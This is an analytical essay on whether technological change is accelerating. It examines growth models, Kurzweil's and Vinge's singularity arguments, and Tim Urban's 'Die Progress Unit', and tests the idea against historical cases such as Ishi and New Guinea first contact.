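# Is technological change accelerating? The evidence, and the "Die Progress Unit" as a measure of it

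## What would it mean for technological change to speed up?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology transforms human life faster in each age than in the age before. Writers have proposed versions of it for well over a century, and many forecasts about artificial intelligence rely on it. In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban gave it a half-joking unit, the Die Progress Unit (DPU), which is how far into the future a person would have to jump for the shock of what they saw to kill them. The idea is hard to test because "change" can refer to several quantities that don't always rise and fall together, and "faster" has two mathematical meanings that people often confuse.

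### What might be accelerating

The easiest quantity to measure is what technology can do, such as the horsepower of a ship or the calculations per second that a thousand dollars will buy. Another is what the economy produces, which economists add up as gross domestic product for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the planet. The hardest to measure is how much daily life changes, though it is probably what most people have in mind. This includes how much of what people know about working, travelling, falling ill or keeping in touch with friends stops being useful within their lifetime.

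Any of these can grow quickly while the others barely change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) uses the internet as an example. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 nodes to 80,000 in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, again in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The percentage growth was the same both times, but only the second increase changed how ordinary people lived.

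Output can lag behind technology too. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini describe how a sector with little innovation can become a bottleneck for every sector that depends on it, so that rapid progress in one sector adds little to total output. They suggest that productivity, meaning output for a given input, may be the closest stand-in for what long-range historians call progress. However, it only loosely tracks changes in daily life. A country can double its output by building more of the same houses and cars, while a free messaging service can change friendships and office hours but barely register in the national accounts.

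### Constant gains, exponential growth and superexponential growth

Suppose some quantity starts at 100. Under constant gains, it adds the same amount every decade. Under exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage every decade, so each doubling takes the same time. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises too, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Figures in brackets are the growth over the preceding decade.

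| Decade | Constant gains | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) | 200 (+100%) |
| 2 | 300 (+50%) | 400 (+100%) | 600 (+200%) |
| 3 | 400 (+33%) | 800 (+100%) | 2,400 (+300%) |
| 4 | 500 (+25%) | 1,600 (+100%) | 12,000 (+400%) |

The exponential column causes most of the confusion. Its gains per decade are 100, 200, 400 and 800, so the amount added shows acceleration, but the growth rate is 100% every decade and shows none. Both readings are correct. In symbols, if x = x₀e^(gt), the amount gained per year is gx, which rises with x, while the growth rate g is constant.

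Which reading matters depends on what the number is supposed to stand for. If people feel change in proportion to the percentage improvement in their tools, exponential growth gives every generation the same jolt. If they feel it through the sheer number of new devices, jobs and rules they have to learn, then exponential growth hands each generation more than its parents had to cope with. Superexponential growth is acceleration on either reading. (An extreme variety, hyperbolic growth, would reach infinity at a finite date.)

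It is hard for people living through a period of growth to tell whether it is exponential or linear, because the two differ little over a few years. At 2% a year, exponential growth adds 10.4% in five years, while a straight line with the same starting slope adds 10%. Over a century, the exponential rises sevenfold and the straight line threefold. Kurzweil calls projecting the recent pace forward the "intuitive linear" view, and blames it for long-range forecasts that fall far short.

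### S-curves, and chains of them

Single technologies rarely fit any of the three columns for long. They usually follow an S-curve, which a forecasting textbook cited in O'Reilly's *Growth Models* describes as a slow start, a rapid and almost exponential rise, and a tapering towards a limit. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate equals r(1 − x/K), where x is the current level, K is the limit and r is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the limit the technology grows at 99% of r, at half the limit at half of r, and at nine-tenths of the limit at a tenth of r. The growth rate therefore falls from the start, but yearly gains rise until the halfway mark, so until then the technology is accelerating only if the word refers to yearly gains.

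It is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who thinks he has fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, fitted one to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that the American figure is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but internet use can't exceed 100%, which should make its ceiling easier to predict than most.

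Kurzweil accepts that every particular method reaches its limits, but he argues that a new method takes over as improvement in the old one levels off, so the technology as a whole keeps improving. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

The average growth rate of such a chain depends on how often new methods arrive and how much each one improves performance. If each method improves performance tenfold before levelling off, and a successor arrives every twenty years, performance grows exponentially at an average of 12% a year. If the gaps shrink from twenty years to fifteen and then ten, the average rises from 12% to 17% to 26%. If the gaps lengthen, or if each new method brings only a fivefold gain, growth slows. A chain of S-curves is compatible with all three outcomes, so finding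 one is little evidence of whether technological change is speeding up.

Evidence on actual chains is mixed. According to eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?*, researchers found that the density of transistors on chips grew in six separate pulses, with the latest decade following a straight line. This clearly departs from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't refute Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and preferred to track computing speed per dollar, which also reflects better chip design. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which compares forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, reports that Moore's law does not hold for every technology, even within a single market. It also found that recent technologies improve faster than old ones, which supports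 acceleration, though only in what technology can do and only in those markets.

Modis and Kurzweil have argued for years over whether the whole chain is itself the middle of a single S-curve. Modis holds that anything under competitive pressure eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Fisher and Severini object that an S-curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as a share of the population, and that fitting one to the whole of history assumes what it is supposed to explain. They have much the same doubt about Kurzweil's exponential, and it seems fair in both cases.

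### From coal to the Singularity

The American historian Henry Adams (1904) tried to quantify the acceleration of technological change in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, using coal as his measure. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

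A fixed doubling time means exponential growth, the middle column of the table. To show that the growth rate had risen, Adams needed slower doublings in earlier centuries, but he had no coal figures for them. He proposed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, remarking that "theory may assume what it likes". His claim that the growth rate had risen therefore rested on guesswork, since his measurements showed a constant rate.

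He then extended the law from coal to the human mind. *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (Adams, 1909) divides the history of thought into phases, each lasting, in years, the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gives way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years follows, then an "ethereal" one of about four, which brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. The rule's answer depends on the unit of time, a flaw that more data could not have repaired. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. Adams treated the scheme as tentative. He allowed that the end might be a long stationary period, and in the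 earlier chapter that the mind would have to reach its limits if it grew like a vegetable.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory in a single sentence, and he gave no argument for the idea. His sentence also mentions "changes in the mode of human life" alongside technology. Kurzweil replaces that phrase with an ellipsis, as do Fisher and Severini, so in their quotations only technology is accelerating.

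Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the word *singularity* its present meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction (entry *Singularity*) records the earliest use in his 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge (1993) set out the mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in making further minds. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

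Vinge distinguished this from von Neumann's remark, which he took to be about ordinary progress. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", with life failing to keep up with technology. If he was wrong, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of design. People would remember the period as a golden age and also as the end of progress. His argument relies fairly little on extrapolating from the past. He used the trend in computer hardware to estimate a date, but he expected the acceleration to come from a new cause that had not yet begun to operate.

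### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, by contrast, argues that the cause has been at work all along. According to his law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, provides better methods for building the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In a talk on the website Edge, he says that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire, whereas a designer now sets some high-level parameters and a computer works out twelve levels of intermediate design.

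His 2001 essay turns this into a small model of computing, in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a speed proportional to V, so dW/dt = cW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. The "rate of progress" that rises exponentially in this model is the yearly gain, while the growth rate c stays constant.

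To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds a second feedback. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, and he assumes this spending, N, grows exponentially. Then dW/dt = cNW, so the growth rate, cN, rises with N. He calls the result double exponential growth, which is one kind of superexponential growth. The exponent in his final formula rises only with the square of time, which is slower, but the equations just before it do give double exponential growth. Even this curve never becomes infinite, as Kurzweil acknowledges. By the Singularity he means a period of growth so steep that it would look like a rupture to people living through it.

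The argument depends on the word "proportional". Suppose that each advance also makes the next one harder to find, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W instead of to W. W still rises forever, but as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The feedback that Kurzweil describes is real, but it is present in this slowing case too. The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of the problems, which can't be determined from the principle alone. Kurzweil answers worries about limits by saying that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on human ingenuity, both of which he considers relatively unbounded. Even if he is right, these resources could become steadily harder to use.

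Fisher and Severini describe the same contest as one between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation. If both grow at the same rate, the result is a steady state, and if innovations grow faster, the result is a singularity.

### How much of this is a dispute about facts?

They argue more broadly that people's views on whether AI will transform society depend mostly on their beliefs about history, and much less on technical knowledge. They divide the participants in this debate into "transformationalists", who expect a profound effect, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that anyone taking a position has to answer three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time frame predictions make sense, and what path technological development will follow. In their view, none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

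Fisher and Severini give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts. They object that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and that only 31% of those approached had answered. Belief in the Singularity may therefore have influenced the results unnoticed. This suspicion is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini don't show that the respondents held that belief.

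On the narrower question of whether technological change is speeding up, their thesis seems about half right. The possibility of machine minds has no bearing on whether coal power or output grew faster in one century than in another. Where decent records exist, we can check whether a series' growth rate rose between two dates. In Adams's own coal figures, the rate was constant from 1840 to 1900. Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. Fisher and Severini themselves contrast "exponential growth" with "steady-state growth", but economists commonly use "steady-state growth" to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential.

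Their thesis holds up much better for the choice of measure, the choice of period and anything about the future. Records of past S-curves don't show how high the next one will go. The periods people choose also vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu declines to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead, while Kurzweil begins his story at the Big Bang. An exponential, a superexponential and the lower half of an S-curve will often fit ten years of data about equally well. Longer records can distinguish these curves, but the further back the records go, the more they depend on guesses like those Adams made for the eighteenth century.

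## What is the Die Progress Unit, and what does it predict?

Urban measures change by imagining how people would react to it, so his DPU needs no coal figures or other records. He introduced the unit on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015, at the start of *The AI Revolution*, a two-part post about artificial intelligence (Urban, 2015). Gizmodo Australia republished the first part, and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, includes the post among its core readings. Urban uses the unit to make readers doubt their sense that the next thirty years will bring roughly as much change as the last thirty.

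### Five trips in a time machine

Urban's story begins with a time traveller bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. In the man's own time, transport relied on animals, and long-distance communication meant shouting or firing a cannon. In 2015 he sees cars on a motorway, meets people who were across the ocean that morning, hears music recorded fifty years earlier and handles a smartphone. Urban thinks the man would be more than shocked and might actually die, even before hearing about the internet or nuclear weapons.

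The man from 1750 then wants to give someone else the same shock, so he goes back about as far again and fetches a man from 1500. This visitor learns startling things about space and physics and has to redraw his map of the world, but everyday life in 1750 doesn't shock him enough to kill him. To find someone who would die of shock, the man from 1750 has to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, and fetch a hunter-gatherer who has never seen a city, a church tower or an ocean-going ship.

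If the hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC brought someone forward from 24,000 BC, that visitor would also be unimpressed. To shock a visitor to death, he would have to bring someone from over 100,000 years earlier, to whom fire and language would be new.

| Visitor from | Brought to | Gap in years | Urban's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2015 | 265 | Might die |
| 1500 | 1750 | 250 | Shocked, but survives |
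| 12,000 BC | 1750 | about 13,750 | Likely dies |
| 24,000 BC | 12,000 BC | 12,000 | Unimpressed |
| Over 100,000 years earlier | 12,000 BC | over 100,000 | Dies |

Urban estimates that a DPU took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years at the pace of progress after the Agricultural Revolution, and a couple of hundred years at the pace after the Industrial Revolution. He attributes the pattern to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

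Urban retold the story with famous people in a 2016 talk at the Wharton School, which Knowledge at Wharton reported. George Washington comes from 1750 to the present and dies of shock. To get the same reaction in 1750, Washington fetches Leonardo da Vinci from about 1500, but Urban has "a hard time thinking da Vinci would die", so Washington too has to find a hunter-gatherer. Urban concluded that DPUs are getting "dramatically shorter". The famous names make the story more vivid but add no evidence, and Leonardo may be the person in 1500 whom unfamiliar machines would have troubled least.

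The most useful comparison is between the visitors from 1500 and 1750, because they travel forward almost the same number of years. If the visitor from 1500 survives and the one from 1750 dies, more changed in the later period, wherever the threshold for dying lies. That seems hard to dispute, even for someone who doubts that shock is a good measure of change or that anyone would literally die of it. But it shows only that change was faster on average after 1750 than before. The visitor to 2015 would also die if change had surged around 1900 and then slowed.

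The lengths of the units are much less certain. A 250-year gap was too short to kill a visitor to 1750 and a 13,750-year gap was long enough, so the unit ending in 1750 could be any length in between. Urban doesn't ask whether a farmer from 3000 BC would have survived 1750, or whether someone from 1850 would survive 2015.

### How long is the next unit?

If we accept Urban's dates, the unit shrank from 100,000 years to 13,750, a factor of about 7, and then to 265, a factor of about 52. He doesn't calculate these factors, but they matter because the length of the next unit depends heavily on how much further it shrinks.

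| Assumed shrinkage | Next unit lasts | It ends in |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 again | 36 years | 2051 |
| By 19, the geometric mean of 7 and 52 | 14 years | 2029 |
| By 52 again | 5 years | 2020 |
| By 370, since the factor itself rose sevenfold | 9 months | 2015 |

The bottom row is the most literal version of the idea of ever-faster shrinkage, and it is plainly wrong. The row above it is nearly as wrong. A visitor from 2015 might have found 2020 alarming, but mostly because of the pandemic rather than new technology.

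Urban himself suggests that people may be as stunned by 2030 as his man from 1750 was by 2015, so the next DPU "might only take a couple decades". That falls between 5 and 36 years, but this range is wide enough to include almost any forecast about the near future. The estimates also depend heavily on the older dates. If the hunter-gatherer unit took 200,000 years, which "over 100,000" allows, the 36-year estimate falls to 18. If the farmer from 3000 BC would have died too, the 5-year estimate rises to 15.

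Urban's intervals are much too uneven for exponential growth, though he tells his readers to think exponentially. Suppose a DPU is a fixed amount of progress, and humanity had accumulated at least one by 12,000 BC. If it had exactly one, it had two by 1750 and three by 2015, so the total doubled in the first interval and rose by half in the second. At a constant growth rate, the doubling would take 1.7 times as long as the rise of half, and a higher starting total would bring the two times closer together. In Urban's story, the first interval is 52 times as long as the second. If a DPU is instead a fixed percentage improvement, exponential growth would make every unit take the same time. Under either definition, his story requires superexponential growth, which is a much stronger claim than exponential growth.

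If every unit is a seventh as long as the one before, all future units together last only 42 years, so infinitely many of them fit in before 2057. A curve that fits this pattern may have to become infinite at a particular date, called a finite-time singularity, and the model must fail before that date.

Kurzweil himself has warned against extending this sort of pattern. In comments that appear in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he says that a chart of past acceleration with logarithmic scales on both axes shows only that something accelerated in the past, and that "It is not valid to extend the line." A logarithmic axis that counts years back from the present cannot show the future. Urban's shrinking intervals have the same problem because they also end at the present.

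### Kurzweil's centuries of progress

Urban bases his "couple decades" on Kurzweil's numbers rather than his own intervals, and makes it conditional on Kurzweil being right. The numbers come from a passage in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where Kurzweil describes the 21st century as bringing roughly a thousand times the progress of the 20th. Kurzweil repeated the figures in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist.

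They all follow from one assumption, that the "paradigm-shift rate" doubles every ten years. This is the rate at which new fundamental methods replace old ones, and Kurzweil treats it as the overall rate of technical progress. If progress in 2000 runs at one unit a year, then t years later it runs at 2^(t/10) units a year. The total for the 20th century is 14.4 units, or about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The total for the 21st century is about 14,800 units, which is 2^10, or 1,024, times as much.

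| Claim | Kurzweil's figure | Exact ten-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20th century, in years at the 2000 rate | 25 (2001 essay), 20 (2005 book) | 14 |
| Time after 2000 to match the 20th century | 14 years | 10 years |
| Time to match it once more | 7 years | 6 years |
| Time for 100 years' progress at the 2000 rate | 25 years | 30 years |
| 21st century, in years at the 2000 rate | 20,000 | 14,800 |
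| 21st century compared with the 20th | about 1,000 times | 1,024 times |

Several of Kurzweil's figures can be reproduced by assuming that each decade progresses throughout at the rate it reaches only at its end. The 20th century then totals 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The first twenty-five years of the 21st century total 20 + 40 + 40, or 100, and the whole century totals about 20,000. The assumption overstates progress in both centuries by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio of a thousand between them.

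The thousandfold ratio is calculated from the ten-year doubling time, so it isn't separate evidence for it. Nobody can observe a "year of progress" directly, so the ratio is only as well supported as the doubling time. It is also very sensitive to that number. If the rate of progress doubled every fifteen years, the 21st century would bring about 100 times the progress of the 20th, and if it doubled every twenty years, 32 times.

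A ten-year doubling time can't have held for long, either. If it had always held, everything people achieved before 1900, from stone tools to the steam engine, would equal about five days of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil avoids this problem because he thinks doublings used to take longer. In his 2001 essay, he says that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially, which would make the thousandfold figure an underestimate, but he got that figure by keeping the doubling time fixed.

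Other people have both overstated and understated these numbers. Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, says the next 90 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000 years. Kurzweil's model gives roughly 10,000 years of change *at today's rate*, which is far more, because by his reckoning change was very slow for most of the last 10,000 years.

The historian Michael Bess, by contrast, overstates the acceleration Kurzweil's model predicts. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book on human enhancement, Bess starts with Kurzweil's intervals of 14 and 7 years and keeps halving them. After fifteen steps, about 27 years from the start, a 20th century's worth of progress takes eight hours. Bess rightly calls this absurd, but Kurzweil's model doesn't predict it. With a ten-year doubling, that much progress would still take about two years at that point. Urban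 also overstates the forecast, reporting that Kurzweil expects several such centuries of progress in a single year a couple of decades after 2021. A ten-year doubling doesn't reach even two a year until around 2050. Bess's more general objection still applies. He compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very fast until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states the law of accelerating returns in terms of the falling cost of information technologies. Instead of giving a figure for centuries of progress, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation.

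That is a huge gain, but it means computing per dollar doubled only about every sixteen months. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that it had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years until 1966, and was by then doubling every year. If it had merely kept doubling every year, the gain between 2005 and 2023 would have been about 260,000-fold. The two series may not track exactly the same machines, but on Kurzweil's own figures, growth since 2005 has been rapid and roughly exponential, with no sign of the rising growth rate he expected.

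### Marty McFly's thirty years

Urban also applies the pattern within a single lifetime. In the 1985 film *Back to the Future*, the teenager Marty McFly travels back to 1955, where he is caught off guard by the newness of television, the price of a soda, the slang and the audience's dislike of shrill electric guitar. Urban argues that a 2015 remake with a teenager sent back to 1985 could have had much more fun, because that teenager would arrive before personal computers, the internet or cell phones and be far more out of place. Urban concludes that more changed between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985.

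This is easier to judge than the fate of a hunter-gatherer, because many people remember all three dates. It also shows a conflict between Urban's picture and Kurzweil's numbers. If progress doubles every ten years, the years from 1985 to 2015 contain eight times as much progress as the thirty years before them, and seven-eighths of all the progress since 1750. Someone who jumped from 1985 to 2015 would therefore meet almost a full DPU of change. Urban doesn't suggest that such a person would nearly die, and it is hard to believe that they would. The same doubling would also complete the next DPU in 2025, only ten years after his post. Either the rate of progress hasn't been doubling every ten years, or shock doesn't increase in proportion to what Kurzweil calls progress.

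Personal computers and cell phones were already on sale in 1985, though few people had them, so part of the change Urban describes is the spread of existing inventions. All his examples of what the teenager would miss come from computing and communication, and he doesn't claim that the cars, kitchens or aeroplanes of 1985 would puzzle anyone.

Urban admits that the years from 2008 to 2015 were less groundbreaking than those from 1995 to 2007, which brought the mass internet, social networks and smartphones. He explains the lull with S-curves and says that a new growth spurt might be developing. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes his view difficult to test over short periods, because a few slow or fast years are then weak evidence about whether technological change is accelerating.

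Four months later, Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, responded to Urban's posts in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He broadly agrees with them, but warns that the claim about 1985 to 2015 is heavily debated and depends on what "rate of advancement" means. He says it might be true of information technology and false of most other areas, such as energy and transport. He names the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon among those who argue that innovation in general has slowed, as well as critics of that view.

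Muehlhauser also says that most of Urban's argument doesn't depend much on who wins this debate. That seems right about the arrival of machine intelligence. Urban's case starts from the falling price of computing, where the claim of rapid progress is safest, and adds the idea that an AI could improve its own design. For dates, the second part of his post on Wait But Why cites a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Fisher and Severini criticise this survey's sample. Urban adds his own estimate of twenty more years to reach superintelligence, which gives 2060. Muehlhauser would rather use only the answers of the most-cited AI researchers, whose median for human-level AI was 2050. These dates don't depend on whether cars and power stations have improved since 1985.

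The suggestion of another DPU by 2030 is easier to doubt, because it is about how different the whole world will look. Recent AI progress makes it easier to imagine software in 2030 astonishing a visitor from 2015, but if only information technology is speeding up, houses, roads and trains could look much as they did. For the visitor to die of shock, either change would have to speed up in many areas of life, or AI would have to be startling enough on its own. Urban's time travellers offer some support for the first possibility but almost none for the second, because what the man from 1750 saw is not evidence of how quickly AI will improve.

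## Can shock serve as a measure of progress?

In Urban's story, the only measure of progress is whether a person survives the shock. Nobody can run this experiment, but we can judge the DPU as we would any measure, by asking whether two careful users would get the same result and whether that result tracks technological progress or something else. There is also some evidence on how people react, because a few have crossed large technological gaps in real life.

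### Problems with the unit

Urban never says how much shock is lethal, and the amount would vary from person to person. Toxicologists have the same problem with poisons, because a dose that kills one animal may leave another unharmed, so they report the dose that kills half of a group. The DPU could similarly be defined as the number of years forward that a random sample of people would have to travel for half of them to die of shock. This definition would be precise, but the number would still be impossible to measure. Recording only whether each traveller died would also discard most of the information about how shocked they were. We know that the man from 1500 survives his visit to 1750, for example, but not whether he nearly died or was barely affected.

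DPUs don't add up as metres do, either. A hunter-gatherer brought from 12,000 BC to 2015 would cross two DPUs, but he may be no more astonished than he would have been in 1750. Someone used to horse-drawn carriages would be amazed by a car, but a carriage and a car might seem about equally strange to someone who has never seen a wheeled vehicle.

The result also depends on who travels. Suppose the visitor from 1500 comes from Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and arrives on the same spot in 1750. He finds Mexico City, with his temples gone, a foreign king, a foreign religion, horses in the streets and a native population that conquest and epidemics have drastically reduced. He might well be at least as shocked as a Mexican of 1750 visiting 2015.

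The shock also depends on what the traveller is shown, and Urban's tours include much more than machines. In the version on Gizmodo Australia, the man from 1750 may go on to hear about general relativity, the man from 1500 learns of European imperialism, and the hunter-gatherer has to take in empires and even the concept of being "inside". The measure therefore combines changes in technology, knowledge, institutions and customs. Decline can also cause shock. A Roman from AD 100, when the city had perhaps a million inhabitants, might be horrified by the Rome of AD 700, where a few tens of thousands lived among the ruins, but few people would call that change progress.

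The three intervals are one writer's guesses, and even three observations would be very few data points. An easy improvement would be to ask a few hundred historians to place the thresholds independently. If their estimates for the length of the unit ending in 1750 ranged from 1,000 to 13,000 years, nobody could use that unit to predict the length of the next one.

Another problem is that the DPU measures shock in the first hours or days, and shock wears off. A change that stuns people for a day may be easier to live with than one they hardly notice at first, such as the gradual loss of their land or work.

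### The case for using it anyway

Economic statistics have problems too. The economist Diane Coyle, who has spent decades studying how to measure progress, writes in *The Measure of Progress* (quoted by Econlib) that the more she has researched these statistics, the less certain she is that "we know anything solid about today's economy".

Changes in kind are especially hard to capture in output figures. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics costing a few cents would now cure. National accounts value those antibiotics at roughly their sale price, although Rothschild would presumably have given much of his fortune for them. The reaction of someone from 1836 to a modern pharmacy could at least reflect that difference.

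Urban's core claim, that life changed less between 1500 and 1750 than between 1750 and 2015, also only ranks the two periods, so most of these problems don't affect it. It seems right for a European villager on almost any tour. In 1750, as in 1500, most people worked the land with animals, lit their rooms with flames, buried many of their children and got their news at the speed of a horse or a ship.

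The Aztec traveller shows that the ordering may not hold everywhere. A defender of the unit could fairly reply that conquest would shock the traveller more than new technology would. But then someone has to separate technological change from everything else before the DPU can measure it, and this can't be done by measuring shock.

The DPU also relies on a psychological assumption, that a bigger technological gap produces a bigger shock. Real cases can test this one.

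### Ishi in San Francisco

In August 1911 a starving man of about fifty came out of the hills near Oroville, California. He was the last known survivor of the Yahi, a people whom settlers had massacred in the 1860s and 1870s, and he had spent some forty years in hiding, living by bow, harpoon and snare. Anthropologists at the University of California called him Ishi and gave him a home in their San Francisco museum. In Urban's story, a hunter-gatherer would probably die on seeing 1750. Ishi survived moving straight to a city with electric trams and telephones.

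Miller (1911), a newspaper reporter, met Ishi the day after he arrived. Her article, *Indian Enigma Is Study for Scientists*, describes the train journey as a great ordeal, which he endured with clenched hands. His interpreter, Sam Batwi, told her that Ishi had been very frightened the day before and now found everything very funny. Ishi loved having pockets. When Miller gave him a police whistle, he was afraid to put it to his lips, but soon he was blowing it with all his might and giggling. Miller's tone is condescending, but the report of how quickly his fear passed comes from Batwi, the only person there who could converse with him fairly freely.

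How advanced something was did not predict how much it impressed Ishi. According to Ceram's *The Last Stone Age American*, cars didn't startle him, though he had never known the wheel, and he remarked that the cliffs in his canyon were higher than the city's tall buildings. Crowds overwhelmed him; for most of his life he had known no more than a dozen people. At the beach he stared at the people and ignored the ocean, and at the theatre he watched the audience instead of the acrobats. Trains did impress him deeply, but he had heard them in the distance for years and taken them for demons. Ceram records only one moment of sheer horror, when Ishi wandered into a hospital morgue and saw the bodies.

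Ishi learned to cope quickly. He worked as an assistant janitor, rode the trolley alone, signed his name to cash cheques and picked up five or six hundred words of English. His doctor and friend Saxton Pope says he soon became expert with the file, saw, vise and other modern tools. *Hunting With Ishi* (Pope 1974, reprinting a 1923 account) says that when his friends took him back to his own country after three years, he didn't want to stay, because he liked the ways of his hosts and believed his homeland was full of the spirits of the dead.

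Ishi's worst fear was of white people, not machines. White people had killed his relatives, so when the sheriff locked him up in Oroville, he expected them to kill him too and refused food. Pope says that he caught every epidemic infection he came into contact with. Rockafellar's chronology in *The Story of Ishi* dates his first hospital stay to 22 November 1911, less than three months after he reached San Francisco, and his death from tuberculosis to March 1916. He had also lost everyone who spoke his language as he did, and in one six-month period 24,000 people visited the museum and watched him make arrowheads and fire.

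Nearly all of this comes from people who liked Ishi, wanted to believe that he was happy with them, and had reasons to exaggerate how big a change he had gone through. Pope calls him "absolutely untouched by civilization", but Miller reports that he had been taking food from ranch houses and deserted camps. He had been living at the edge of the industrial world for decades, so his case is weaker evidence against the DPU than it first appears.

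### First contact in the New Guinea Highlands

The farmers of the New Guinea Highlands had less warning. In 1930 the Australian prospector Michael Leahy walked into valleys that outsiders thought were almost empty. Over a million people lived there, who had stone tools but no metal, money or writing. World Rainforest Movement's *First Contact in Papua New Guinea* includes Highlanders' recollections from decades later. Most took the strangers for returning ancestors or beings from the sky. Some covered their noses with scented leaves because they thought the newcomers' smell would kill them.

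People facing much the same technological gap reacted with fear, joy or curiosity, sometimes in the same crowd. The Los Angeles Times' *Voices of Ancestors Sing Across Time* describes an old man rubbing an anthropologist's leg to see whether the white was paint, and older women weeping with joy because they thought their dead had returned. In *Stone Age Natives*, a 1935 newspaper report on Papers Past, a missionary recalled that some people screamed, some shook hands and some picked the missionaries up and held them in the air.

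Leahy and his brothers brought many things that could amaze Highlanders. Australian Screen's *First Contact*, notes on a documentary that uses Leahy's own footage, lists aeroplanes, rifles, steel axes, tin cans and a gramophone. But Savage Minds' *About Yali* argues that Highlanders found the Australians socially significant only once the Australians showed that they valued what Highlanders already valued.

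Ordinary objects could be more alarming than machines. When a colonial patrol offered gifts to the Etoro people later in the 1930s, the Etoro feared that accepting would bind them to the spirit world and that everyone might die. People further along the trail came home to find axes and cloth hanging from their rafters and left them there, according to the World Rainforest Movement. A steel axe is a small technological surprise to someone who already owns a stone one. They dreaded the axes because of their beliefs about who had left them, but an observer using the DPU could easily have mistaken that dread for shock at the steel.

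The newcomers also gave people good reason to be afraid. Near Mount Hagen in 1933, a party of miners and a colonial officer shot three men dead in front of a crowd, and one witness thought lightning was eating people. The later patrol killed or wounded more than fourteen of the Wola people. Anderson (2008) writes in *Early perceptions of an epidemic* that influenza and other new illnesses sometimes reached the high valleys before the newcomers did.

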